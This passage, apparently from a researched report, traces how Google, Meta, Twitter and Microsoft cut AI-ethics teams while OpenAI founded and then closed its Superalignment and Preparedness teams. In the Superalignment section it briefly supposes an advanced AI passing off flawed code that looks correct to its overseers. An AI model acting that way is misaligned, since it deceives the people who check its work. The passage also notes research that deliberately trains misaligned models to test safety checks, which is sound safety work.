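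Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021) reported in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* that Bengio, whom both women had considered an ally, resigned on 6 April. In four months the team had lost both its leaders and the manager above them. Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna later joined her, and Mitchell became chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

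### Whether Google's team grew

On 11 May 2021 Croak announced that her team would double to 200 researchers. *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Kanebridge News, gives the timing only as "the coming years". Croak's argument was partly that doing things unethically "severely damages the brand". Meredith Whittaker, who had left Google in 2019 after clashing with its managers over AI ethics, was scornful, pointing out in Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021) that Google was promising to double a group it had "just very publicly decimated".

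The promise concerned Croak's whole organisation, which must have had about 100 people, rather than the dozen in Ethical AI. The makeup of that organisation is unclear. A Google representative said in May 2021 that it combined 10 teams. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) put the number at "dozens", and its head of product later recalled five or six. The makeup affects the count because a company can enlarge an organisation by moving in people who already do the same work elsewhere.

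The update also described Croak's team as still "growing to 200 experts". In March 2022 a Google employee, Jana (2022), wrote in *Lift as you lead* that Croak's team and Responsible Innovation, the separate team that applies the AI Principles, had more than 200 people between them, so Croak's team alone was probably still short of 200. Three months later Hanna, who had left in February, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Croak replied that her teams were continuing to grow. Google refused to give the reporter figures, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* (2022). Company-wide layoffs in January 2023 removed at least three of the responsible-AI staff, including the head of governance and programmes.

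Croak's organisation may well have grown somewhat, but no public evidence shows that it reached 200 people, and Google could have settled the question by publishing its headcount. Google said that Responsible Innovation expanded in 2022. Its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) adds that Responsible Innovation had recently moved into the company's compliance office.

Extra staff would not have given Croak's researchers more power over products. Blake Lemoine, an engineer on her team who soon became famous for claiming that a Google chatbot was sentient, told Tech Brew that divisions such as Search and YouTube did not have to request the team's reviews. He said a few, including YouTube, requested them anyway.

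Google's promise to review language models before launch was similarly weak, because reviewers could influence the release of its chatbot Bard but not delay it. In 2021 a council of senior Google executives had ruled that no large language model should launch without a full review under the AI Principles. In early 2023, as the company hurried to release Bard to compete with ChatGPT, members of Responsible Innovation judged that it was not ready because it could cause harm. Their leader, Jen Gennai, overruled them, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprinted Bloomberg investigation. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited "experimental" launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

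### Meta's Responsible Innovation team

On 8 September 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team. The team had around 20 engineers, ethicists and others, according to APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*, although GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team* reports dozens. They looked for possible harms in new products and in changes to existing ones, including virtual reality headsets, so AI was only part of their work. According to PC Gamer, the team was formed in the aftermath of the 2016 US election, and its advice included leaving a race filter out of Facebook's dating service.

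In June 2021 Margaret Gould Stewart, the vice president in charge, published a post explaining why she was optimistic about the team. Meta closed the team a year later, and Taylor (2022), *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, included the contrast in its headline.

A spokesperson said that most members of the team would do similar work elsewhere in Meta, so at least some of its work was meant to continue, though the company did not guarantee them jobs. Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'* states that the company gave no reason for the closure. According to other reports of the same statement, however, Meta closed the team because it preferred teams for specific issues to a single general team.

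That reason is plausible, because Meta was dispersing other central groups at the time. In June 2022 it had handed its AI product work to the product divisions and moved its separate Responsible AI organisation into a team called Social Impact (Meta, 2022). But issue-specific teams are a poor replacement for Responsible Innovation, whose purpose Stewart had described as helping product teams find harms "across a broad spectrum of societal issues and dilemmas". It could examine a new product before anyone knew which kind of harm to expect, whereas a team for teenagers' mental health or election interference handles a harm that somebody has already identified.

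Cost-cutting is the other likely cause. People Matters' *Meta dissolves its ‘Responsible Innovation team’ in charge of making products ethical* notes that a few months earlier Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had frozen hiring to cut costs and predicted that many teams would shrink. In November Meta laid off 11,000 people, or 13 percent of its staff, which implies a workforce of about 85,000. The Responsible Innovation team had only twenty people, and Meta meant to keep most of them, so closing it saved very little by itself. Budget pressure probably mattered mainly because it made managers ask which separate units they still needed.

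### Twitter's ethics team

Twitter's team was called Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability, which its staff shortened to META. The team was unrelated to the company Meta. Its exact founding date is unclear, but TechPoint, an organisation for Indiana's technology industry, says the team moved out of a "research silo" around 2020 to work alongside the product teams. Rumman Chowdhury, who had previously run a company that audited algorithms, became its director in early 2021.

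By then Twitter had a public problem with bias. When a photo was too large for the timeline, Twitter cropped it automatically with a model that predicted which part people would look at first. In September 2020 users posted photos with one white face and one Black face, and the previews often showed the white one. Twitter apologised and promised to investigate.

The company published its study in May 2021. The researchers paired pictures of people from different groups and recorded whose face the model favoured. The results differed from equal treatment by 8 percent in favour of women over men and 4 percent in favour of white people over Black people. The difference in favour of white people was 7 percent among women and 2 percent among men. The researchers also tested a complaint that the model focused on women's bodies and found no evidence for it. In about 3 percent of pictures, the crop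 was away from the head, usually centred on something like the number on a sports shirt.

Twitter began showing ordinary single photos uncropped in its mobile apps instead of retraining the model to reduce these differences. Chowdhury wrote that people should decide how to crop a picture. The company had started testing uncropped photos in March, before the study came out, so the study was not the only cause. Even so, few responsible-AI teams had seen their company largely give up a feature because of bias.

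Public criticism had given Twitter's team a problem to work on, and in the summer of 2021 the team invited more criticism by running what Gizmodo calls a first-of-its-kind "algorithmic bias bounty". Software companies have long paid outsiders to find security flaws. Twitter similarly offered prizes for finding harms in the cropping model, whose code it had released. The winner, a graduate student named Bogdan Kulynych, made small changes to computer-generated faces and measured how the model's scores changed. The model tended to score faces higher when they looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

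Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. On 4 November the company laid off almost half its workforce, about 3,700 people, including the whole ethics team and the human rights team, according to The Quint. Musk said there was no choice when Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. Joan Deitchman, an engineering manager on the ethics team, listed the team's work on transparency, ethics tools and how algorithms amplify some posts, and wrote, "All that is gone." Desmond reproduces her message in *Update on AI Ethics*. Unlike Meta, Twitter announced no plan for others to take over the work.

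Twitter's losses explain why it made large cuts, but not why this team lost everybody. If the company had picked half its staff at random, a team of ten would have had about a one in a thousand chance of losing everyone. Companies do not pick at random, so somebody presumably decided that Twitter could do without the team. That decision is somewhat odd, because Musk had promised to publish Twitter's recommendation algorithm and the team was studying how such algorithms behaved. Chowdhury thought politics had played a part. The Berkman Klein Center (2023) quotes her as saying that people mistook ethics work for "some like, woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific. She had just lost her job and is not a neutral witness, but her view would explain the choice of team better than the losses do.

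### What public attention did for each team

At Google, public attention helped the team but did little for the people who had made it known. Before December 2020, the team's reputation gave its advice more weight. It also meant that a critical paper would be widely read, which may be one reason managers objected to this one. After the dismissals, attention made the team harder to close. The conference that had accepted the paper suspended Google's sponsorship, and Luke Stark, a Canadian academic, turned down a $60,000 grant. Dean admitted in May 2021 that the company had taken a "reputational hit". Google responded with a larger organisation, a respected leader and more legal control over research. Critics who think companies keep safety teams for show can cite Google's promise to double the staff, which it made five months after the scandal began and without a deadline.

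The case also supports the explanation that a team depends on its leader. Mitchell had built the group and, with Gebru, protected it from the rest of the company. After both were gone, members told Bloomberg they did not know what would come next.

Public attention probably made little difference to Meta's Responsible Innovation team. The company had last faced intense scrutiny in autumn 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research on the harms of its products and testified in the Senate. Meta closed the team about eleven months after her testimony. That timing is consistent with a fall in attention, but it is at least as consistent with the hiring freeze and the dispersal of other central teams. The team was also too little known to help Meta much in impressing outsiders.

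Twitter closed its team while the takeover was among the most heavily covered business stories in the world, which counts against the view that companies drop these teams when the public loses interest. Amnesty International USA (2022) condemned the layoffs within days, but nothing changed. Meyer and Rowan's theory may explain why. A safety programme gives a company legitimacy only with people who consider it appropriate, and a new owner may not care about their approval. If Chowdhury was right about the politics, the team's public profile may even have made it a target.

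Triveni Gandhi, who led responsible AI at the software company Dataiku, at first feared that her corporate clients would copy Twitter, but she then told VentureBeat that the news had given them a "sense of resolve" to do better. Her clients were hardly typical, since they were buying tools for this kind of work. In 2023, several large technology companies made their own cuts.

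## 2023: responsible-AI teams cut, catastrophic-risk teams founded

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than four weeks after Twitter laid off its ethics team. The chatbot set off the largest wave of public attention AI had yet received. Over the next twelve months, several companies cut or closed responsible-AI teams, while OpenAI founded two teams to work on catastrophic risks. This difference suggests that companies did not simply keep more safety staff when public attention rose, since both kinds of team would then have grown.

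### The attention wave

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles about AI published on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after it. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842, a little more than sixfold, although they report a tenfold rise in the abstract. They found the articles through Google, which may favour newer pages, so the true rise could be somewhat smaller.

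They also used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a crime. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Because the total number of articles had grown so much, the number with such a label rose from about 50 a month to roughly 380.

Four events in 2023 then drew in governments:

- In late March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it.
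- On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.
- On 21 July seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models for biological and cyber risks before release and to guard them against theft, and also to do research on bias and privacy.
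- On 1 and 2 November the British government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft had already broken up most of one responsible-AI team, Ethics and Society, before ChatGPT came out. The team was largest in 2020, with about 30 engineers, designers, philosophers and others, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, but a former employee said that people would read them and say, "I don't know how this applies." Ethics and Society helped designers apply the company's AI principles and rules to particular products, and wrote new rules where there were none. It also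 invented a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagine the harms their product might cause.

In 2022 the team examined Bing Image Creator, a Microsoft tool that uses an OpenAI model to make pictures from written descriptions. It found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced pictures that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. The team warned in a memo that this could reduce artists' income and damage Microsoft's brand. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace to sell artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a handful of countries that October. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. The team could only advise on launches.

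The same month, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in a reorganisation and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained why. He said that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models, and the ones after them, "into customers hands at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider, given the harm that Microsoft's products had already done to society. "I don't think I will," he said, because the pressures would stay the same. He denied that the team was going away, saying that it was "evolving" and that more of the work would happen inside the product teams.

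In January 2023 Microsoft announced 10,000 layoffs, and in February it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. On 6 March Montgomery told the remaining members on a video call that the company was eliminating their team. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* dates the closure to January, probably because Microsoft announced the wider layoffs that month.

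Microsoft replied that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people responsible for this work in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. It said that "hundreds" of employees now worked on AI ethics (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*). The company did not publish yearly figures, so outsiders could not check the growth, but the claim is believable, since closing a team of seven would barely affect a total in the hundreds.

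But the growth does not answer the former members' objection that scattered staff could not do what a central team could. An ethics specialist inside a product team answers to a manager whose job is to ship the product. Ethics and Society worked across products and could apply what it learned from one to the next. Joanna Bryson, whom Google had named to its short-lived advisory council in 2019, had once visited Microsoft and found ethical principles embedded across the company. But in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023), she said this effort was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the centre.

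### The Financial Times tally

On 29 March 2023, the day the press reported the pause letter, the Financial Times published a tally of cuts to responsible-AI staff at five companies. Much of it was already public, and some of the cuts were months old.

| Company | Team or staff | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Responsible Innovation | Closed; most members reassigned | September 2022 |
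| Twitter | Ethics team | Whole team laid off | November 2022 |
| Google | Responsible-AI staff | Laid off; number not published | January 2023 |
| Microsoft | Ethics and Society | Most members moved in October 2022; the rest laid off | March 2023 |
| Amazon | Responsible-AI staff at Twitch, its live-streaming service | Laid off | March 2023 |

The cuts at Meta and Twitter, and most of those at Microsoft, came before ChatGPT, so the wave of attention that followed could not have caused them. This makes the tally weaker evidence of a reaction to the AI boom than it appears from its date.

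The details are also disputed. A Google spokesperson called the claims "inaccurate" and said the company was still investing in these teams, but Google would not say how many of its 12,000 layoffs affected them. Bove wrote that Amazon had laid off Twitch's ethical AI unit, but ABC 17 News' *‘It’s an especially bad time’* mentions only "some employees" who worked on responsible AI and related matters.

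The tally covered dozens of people, whereas technology companies had shed nearly 160,000 jobs in 2022 and more than 101,000 in early 2023, according to Layoffs.fyi figures that PYMNTS reported. The cuts could still matter because the teams were small to begin with. Andrew Strait, a former DeepMind ethics researcher then at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the Financial Times that the cuts were shocking at a time when companies arguably needed "more of those teams than ever".

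### Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta's Responsible AI team was separate from the Responsible Innovation team, which Meta had closed in 2022. Sources disagree about when the Responsible AI team began. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* reports that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, an architect of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, took charge of it in 2018 to reduce the algorithm's tendency to promote disinformation and hate speech. IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* says it was founded in 2019. Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, a partly machine-written summary of a Business Insider investigation, says the team started with 30 people in 2020, grew to nearly 40 and then shrank to about 25.

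As the team shrank, its task shifted from preventing harm towards legal compliance, according to Benzinga. One employee described the new task as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Jerome Pesenti, who had run Meta's AI group until 2022, thought this change reasonable but admitted that not everyone welcomed it. The team published more than 20 "system cards", which explain how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show people. But Business Insider called it a "shell of a team" after the restructuring and said it had little autonomy, according to ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well*.

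On 18 November 2023 Meta confirmed that it was splitting up what remained of its Responsible AI team, after laying off some members earlier in the year. Most of the remaining members would join its generative AI group and others would work on AI infrastructure (Kaur, 2023, *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*). A spokesperson said that the company wanted these staff closer to product development and that they would keep working to prevent harm.

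The move came just over two weeks after the Bletchley summit and less than three weeks after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. If the company had kept the team only to impress outsiders, this would have been an odd time to break it up. But the news attracted less notice than it might have because OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before.

Michael Bennett, who led responsible AI at Northeastern University, suggested a less obvious reason in TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. He said Meta might expect to need staff who could comply with upcoming laws in Europe and the United States more than advice from in-house ethicists. If so, political attention to AI harm could reduce demand for a responsible-AI team by creating demand for lawyers and compliance staff. Benzinga's account of the team's turn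 towards compliance fits this explanation, but Bennett was speculating, and Meta did not give that reason.

### OpenAI founds Superalignment

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team.

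Existing methods depended on people being able to tell which of a model's answers was better. If a future system wrote a program too long and complex for anyone to check, people might reward it for code that looked right but contained a serious flaw.

OpenAI planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then run it on a huge scale to solve the harder problem. There were three steps:

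1. Train the system. People would use other AI systems to help them judge its work, and researchers would study how well training on tasks that people can check carries over to tasks they cannot.
2. Validate the result. Automated tools would search for bad behaviour, and also for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. Stress-test the whole process. Researchers would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether their tests caught the worst of them.

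An untrustworthy automated researcher could produce untrustworthy alignment research, a problem the plan's last two steps were meant to address. Aiming for roughly human ability would also help, since people have a better chance of checking work at their own level. OpenAI admitted that success was not guaranteed.

Leike wrote that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI also added researchers from other teams and recruited more from outside. It said this work was in addition to its existing work on bias, misuse and other present harms.

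Computing power, or "compute", was scarce and expensive, but OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of what it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. In its progress report for the Bletchley summit, OpenAI put the cut-off at June 2023. Because the cut-off was fixed, the pledge would become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company acquired more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the pledge would come to 20 units, or five a year if spread evenly. If the company then used 200 units in 2026 alone, five units would be only 2.5 percent of that year's total.

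Even this reading is uncertain. A source told Fortune (2024) that there was never a clear way to calculate the share. About six people familiar with the team said it never got close to 20 percent before OpenAI closed it in May 2024.

### OpenAI founds Preparedness

OpenAI announced its second team, Preparedness, on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit. Aleksander Mądry, a machine-learning professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team. It was to test each new model for dangerous abilities, unlike Superalignment, which was to study systems that did not yet exist. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* presented the team alongside the company's White House commitments and its contributions to the summit.

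The team held a competition to find risks it had missed, offering $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best ideas for catastrophic misuse. About 70 percent of entrants stressed that OpenAI's models could make malicious people more persuasive, for example in radicalising others online. Responsible-AI teams had long worried about political manipulation, so they and the catastrophic-risk teams shared some concerns despite their different names.

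On 18 December OpenAI published the rules the team would work under, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death to many people. It covers four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy or improve itself without help. Each category has four levels of risk. The table simplifies the definitions for two of them.

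| Level | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Cyberattacks | If this is the risk after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | About as useful as a textbook or search engine | Helps only with side tasks such as translation | OpenAI may release the model |
| Medium | Gives experts meaningful help in creating a known threat | Makes attackers much faster, for example by halving the time for key tasks | OpenAI may release the model |
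| High | Lets someone with basic training create a threat, or an expert develop a new one | Finds ways into well-defended systems without human help | OpenAI may develop the model further but not release it |
| Critical | Lets anyone create a known threat, or an expert develop a highly dangerous new one | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in any software | OpenAI must stop improving the model's capabilities |

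The team was to measure each risk twice. First it would test versions of the model without safeguards, including versions trained for the misuse in question, to see the worst the model could do. Then it would repeat the tests with safeguards in place. OpenAI would use the second score to decide whether it could release the model.

If a new model reached the high level for persuasion in the first test, OpenAI would tighten security against theft and delay the release until safeguards brought the risk down to medium. The team would also repeat its tests during training, including whenever a model's effective compute had more than doubled.

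Preparedness could not stop a release itself. It sent a monthly report to the company's leaders, its board and a Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leaders appointed. The group made recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate made the decision and could do so without the group. Only the board could overrule them. Still, Preparedness could cite a written threshold and reported regularly to the board, while Microsoft's team had depended on persuading product managers with a memo.

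In Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), Mądry said, "We really need to have science." OpenAI acknowledged in the framework itself that there was little science yet and that its thresholds were speculative. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that the framework existed and thought it better than expected, but he judged that the critical thresholds were too high, that several passages were too vague, and that the system would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit. His last worry was reasonable because OpenAI wrote the tests, scored them and could change the rules. In 2025, a later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* replaced the fixed limit on release with a requirement to "sufficiently" minimise the risks of a model that reached the high level.

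### Why the two kinds of team changed in opposite directions

OpenAI, which founded the new teams, was not among the companies that made the cuts. Large companies such as Google and Meta, which had built up ethics and election-safety teams after 2016, were shrinking in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI was younger and growing fast, with billions of dollars from Microsoft. It promised Superalignment a share of the computing power that Microsoft supplied, in the same year that Microsoft closed Ethics and Society. No company is known to have chosen between the two kinds of team, so a single trade-off is a less likely explanation.

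#### A shift in the harms that drew attention

Many people believed that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from present harms. Timnit Gebru and colleagues at her new institute answered the pause letter by calling for action on concrete problems instead. A *Nature* editorial that summer was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to such criticism, granted that resources are limited but asked why people should not care about both. If the critics were right, companies would have had less reason to keep responsible-AI teams and more reason to found catastrophic-risk teams.

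The evidence doesn't show a fall in attention to present harms. Ryazanov and colleagues had two people classify 400 sentences containing danger-related language, half from before ChatGPT's launch and half from after. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds. Much of the increase concerned particular uses of AI, such as fraud and abuse. Sentences about vague threats from AI also became more common, rising from 13 or 16 percent, depending on who classified them, to about 30 percent. This is evidence against one kind of concern crowding out the other, at least until May 2023, when the sample ends.

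The debate moved the same way in Sweden, where *Setting the AI Agenda* classified 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI and found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. That is a small sample from one country, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviewed policy and public debate more widely and also found little support for the claim that existential risk distracts from current harms. In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms.

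But an experiment on readers cannot show how executives divide a budget, and governments may have influenced executives more than newspapers did. The Bletchley summit focused on the most capable models. Techopedia found it ironic that Britain was hosting the summit soon after disbanding its own advisory board on ethics. Officials were asking OpenAI specifically about catastrophic risks, and it founded Preparedness within days of having to answer them in public. A shift in official attention helps explain why OpenAI founded the team, or at least when. It does not explain the cuts to responsible-AI teams, because Biden's executive order and the European Union's draft AI Act also covered discrimination, so governments were still asking about the harms those teams dealt with.

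#### Layoffs

Company-wide layoffs explain the timing of several cuts better than public attention does. Google's responsible-AI staff and the last seven members of Ethics and Society lost their jobs in such layoffs. Managers looking for savings often start with teams like these. Rumman Chowdhury, the former head of Twitter's ethics team, said that AI ethics was "seen as a cost center, not a revenue center", in comments reported by the news site Prasashan.

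Still, Microsoft's 10,000 layoffs came to less than 5 percent of its workforce, but they eliminated all that remained of Ethics and Society. Three months before announcing the layoffs, Microsoft had moved most of the team to other jobs in the company, which saved little money. Meta also saved no salaries when it moved people to other groups in November. Layoffs made it easier to eliminate teams that executives had already decided to break up.

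#### Competition to ship

Direct evidence of motive is rare in this history, but it exists for Microsoft's October reorganisation. Montgomery told the team that he was moving people because the company's leaders wanted OpenAI's models in products quickly. He was speaking privately, before ChatGPT had made the race public, and had no obvious reason to invent an explanation that made the company look bad. A lot of revenue was at stake, with Microsoft telling investors in early 2023 that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year.

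The evidence for Meta's motive is circumstantial. The company was trying to catch up with its rivals in generative AI, and it moved most of its Responsible AI team to the group building those products. It might have done this to make the products safer or to add staff to help it catch up. Knowing whether the team's members still had time for safety work would help show which, but Meta did not publish any account of what they did after the move.

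Competition can also explain why catastrophic-risk teams were easier to tolerate. A team like Ethics and Society raised problems with products that were nearly ready, such as Bing Image Creator, and fixing them took time. Superalignment studied future systems, so it could not delay a current one. Preparedness could, but only if a model's risk reached the high level, and OpenAI rated the models it released in 2024 no higher than medium. Neither team therefore slowed OpenAI much at first. But competition cannot explain why OpenAI founded them, or why it promised one of them so much compute when its product teams wanted as much as they could get.

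#### The founders' beliefs

OpenAI's leaders had worried about advanced AI since they founded the company in 2015, and the plan for Superalignment predated the wave of public attention. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, OpenAI had described an alignment programme with three parts: training models with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other models, and training them to do alignment research. The automated researcher OpenAI planned in July 2023 was a larger version of the third part. Leike had led the earlier work, and Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, now made Superalignment his main research focus, which suggests that the team was not set up mainly to reassure the public.

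The beliefs of OpenAI's leaders do not explain the timing of the pledge as well, because they had held those beliefs for years without promising a fifth of their compute. Technical progress may partly explain the delay. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and in July OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. Public concern could also have made a large, specific pledge more attractive, since the press could easily report it but outsiders would struggle to check whether OpenAI kept it.

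Preparedness fits better than Superalignment with the view that safety teams are partly for show. OpenAI announced it for a summit, and its head, Aleksander Mądry, presented its work to a Senate forum on 6 December, before its framework was public (Mądry 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*). But a team can help a company's reputation and still do real work, and the framework contained definitions precise enough for outsiders to criticise.

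OpenAI was also partly responsible for the attention. Its product started the wave, and in May 2023 Altman signed the extinction statement and asked the Senate to regulate his industry. The attention came before the new teams, but this is weaker evidence of outside pressure than it would be at a company that had kept quiet, because the same people's fears may have led to both the public warnings and the teams. That also left Superalignment dependent on a few individuals, and both of its leaders resigned in May 2024.

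## 2024: OpenAI closes two safety teams and Google moves its own

### Superalignment after the board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who led Superalignment with Jan Leike, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part, and Altman returned within a week. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats, as two members of Congress later noted in a letter to Altman (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

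Sutskever never returned to work, although he formally remained an employee until May. Superalignment, the team for controlling AI much more capable than people, continued without him. OpenAI divided its compute among teams every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budgets. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. In December 2023 the team still published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. But the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

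Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage worsened after the board crisis, while one said it had been a problem from the start. Both accounts could be right. His sources also said that nobody else on the team had Sutskever's political influence in arguments over compute. This supports the view that a team depends on its leader, but Sutskever's loss of influence in November 2023 mattered more than his resignation in May 2024.

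### The end of Superalignment

Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024, a day after OpenAI presented its new model GPT-4o. Leike immediately followed with a post that read "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). On Friday he said he had resigned because he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, his team had sometimes struggled for compute, and safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team (Goldman, 2024). The company told the 25 or so remaining members that it was reassigning them. The team had lasted just over ten months of its four-year plan.

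No member is known to have lost a job in the closure, and Quartz reported that OpenAI had told Wired its other research efforts would absorb the work. OpenAI therefore dissolved the team and embedded its work elsewhere. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more sympathetic than most commentators, though he granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Embedding has an advantage for alignment research because researchers who sit with the people training a model can try their ideas on it early.

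However, a group preparing the next release has little need for research on models that do not exist yet. In their reply to Leike, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They favoured rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", which Kahn read as putting more weight on testing models in development than on theories about later ones. So OpenAI changed its priorities as well as its structure. It continued some alignment research, and at the end of May John Schulman, a co-founder, held the title of Head of Alignment Science. In August he left for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined.

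### OpenAI's account of the compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. A year later, five senators asked whether it would keep the promise. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that it would, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The next day Altman posted that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company", and that OpenAI had said so in July 2023, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, which reproduces the post.

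Altman's version was only partly accurate. The original announcement described Superalignment as the company's main research bet and expected other teams to contribute, so the compute never belonged to one team alone. But the compute's stated purpose was superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than safety. Suppose the pledge came to 20 units of compute, and OpenAI was going to spend 15 on testing and filtering its current products anyway. Under Altman's version, it would need to find only five more and could spend those on current products too.

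The pledge also had no timetable. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect equal yearly shares or a tiny amount for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If the bulk was due in the fourth year, OpenAI could not yet have broken its promise in May 2024, because more than three years remained. Without a timetable, the pledge was almost useless to Superalignment, which had no agreed amount to demand in any given quarter.

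### How the closure drew attention

Public attention to Superalignment grew because OpenAI closed it, just as the dismissals at Google in 2020 and 2021 had increased attention to the team there. Within days, the legal scholar Salib (2024) wrote about the closure for a national-security audience in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, and journalists began looking into the conditions under which people left OpenAI.

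Questions from legislators are better evidence of this reaction than the number of articles about OpenAI that month, because the company was also in the news for releasing GPT-4o and for the actress Scarlett Johansson's accusation that it had imitated her voice. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) sent Altman twelve questions on 22 July. The first concerned the compute pledge, and the letter's footnotes cite Kahn's article on it and a Vox article about the resignations of Sutskever and Leike. In this case, the letter documents the links from a team's closure to press coverage and then to political attention.

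Vox had also reported that OpenAI's exit agreements required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise itself. If they refused to sign, or broke the agreement later, they could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. In late May the company began releasing former employees from the terms.

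These agreements probably also distorted what outsiders knew about safety teams before 2024. People who had just left a team were best placed to explain its decline, but they had a lot of money at stake. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both.

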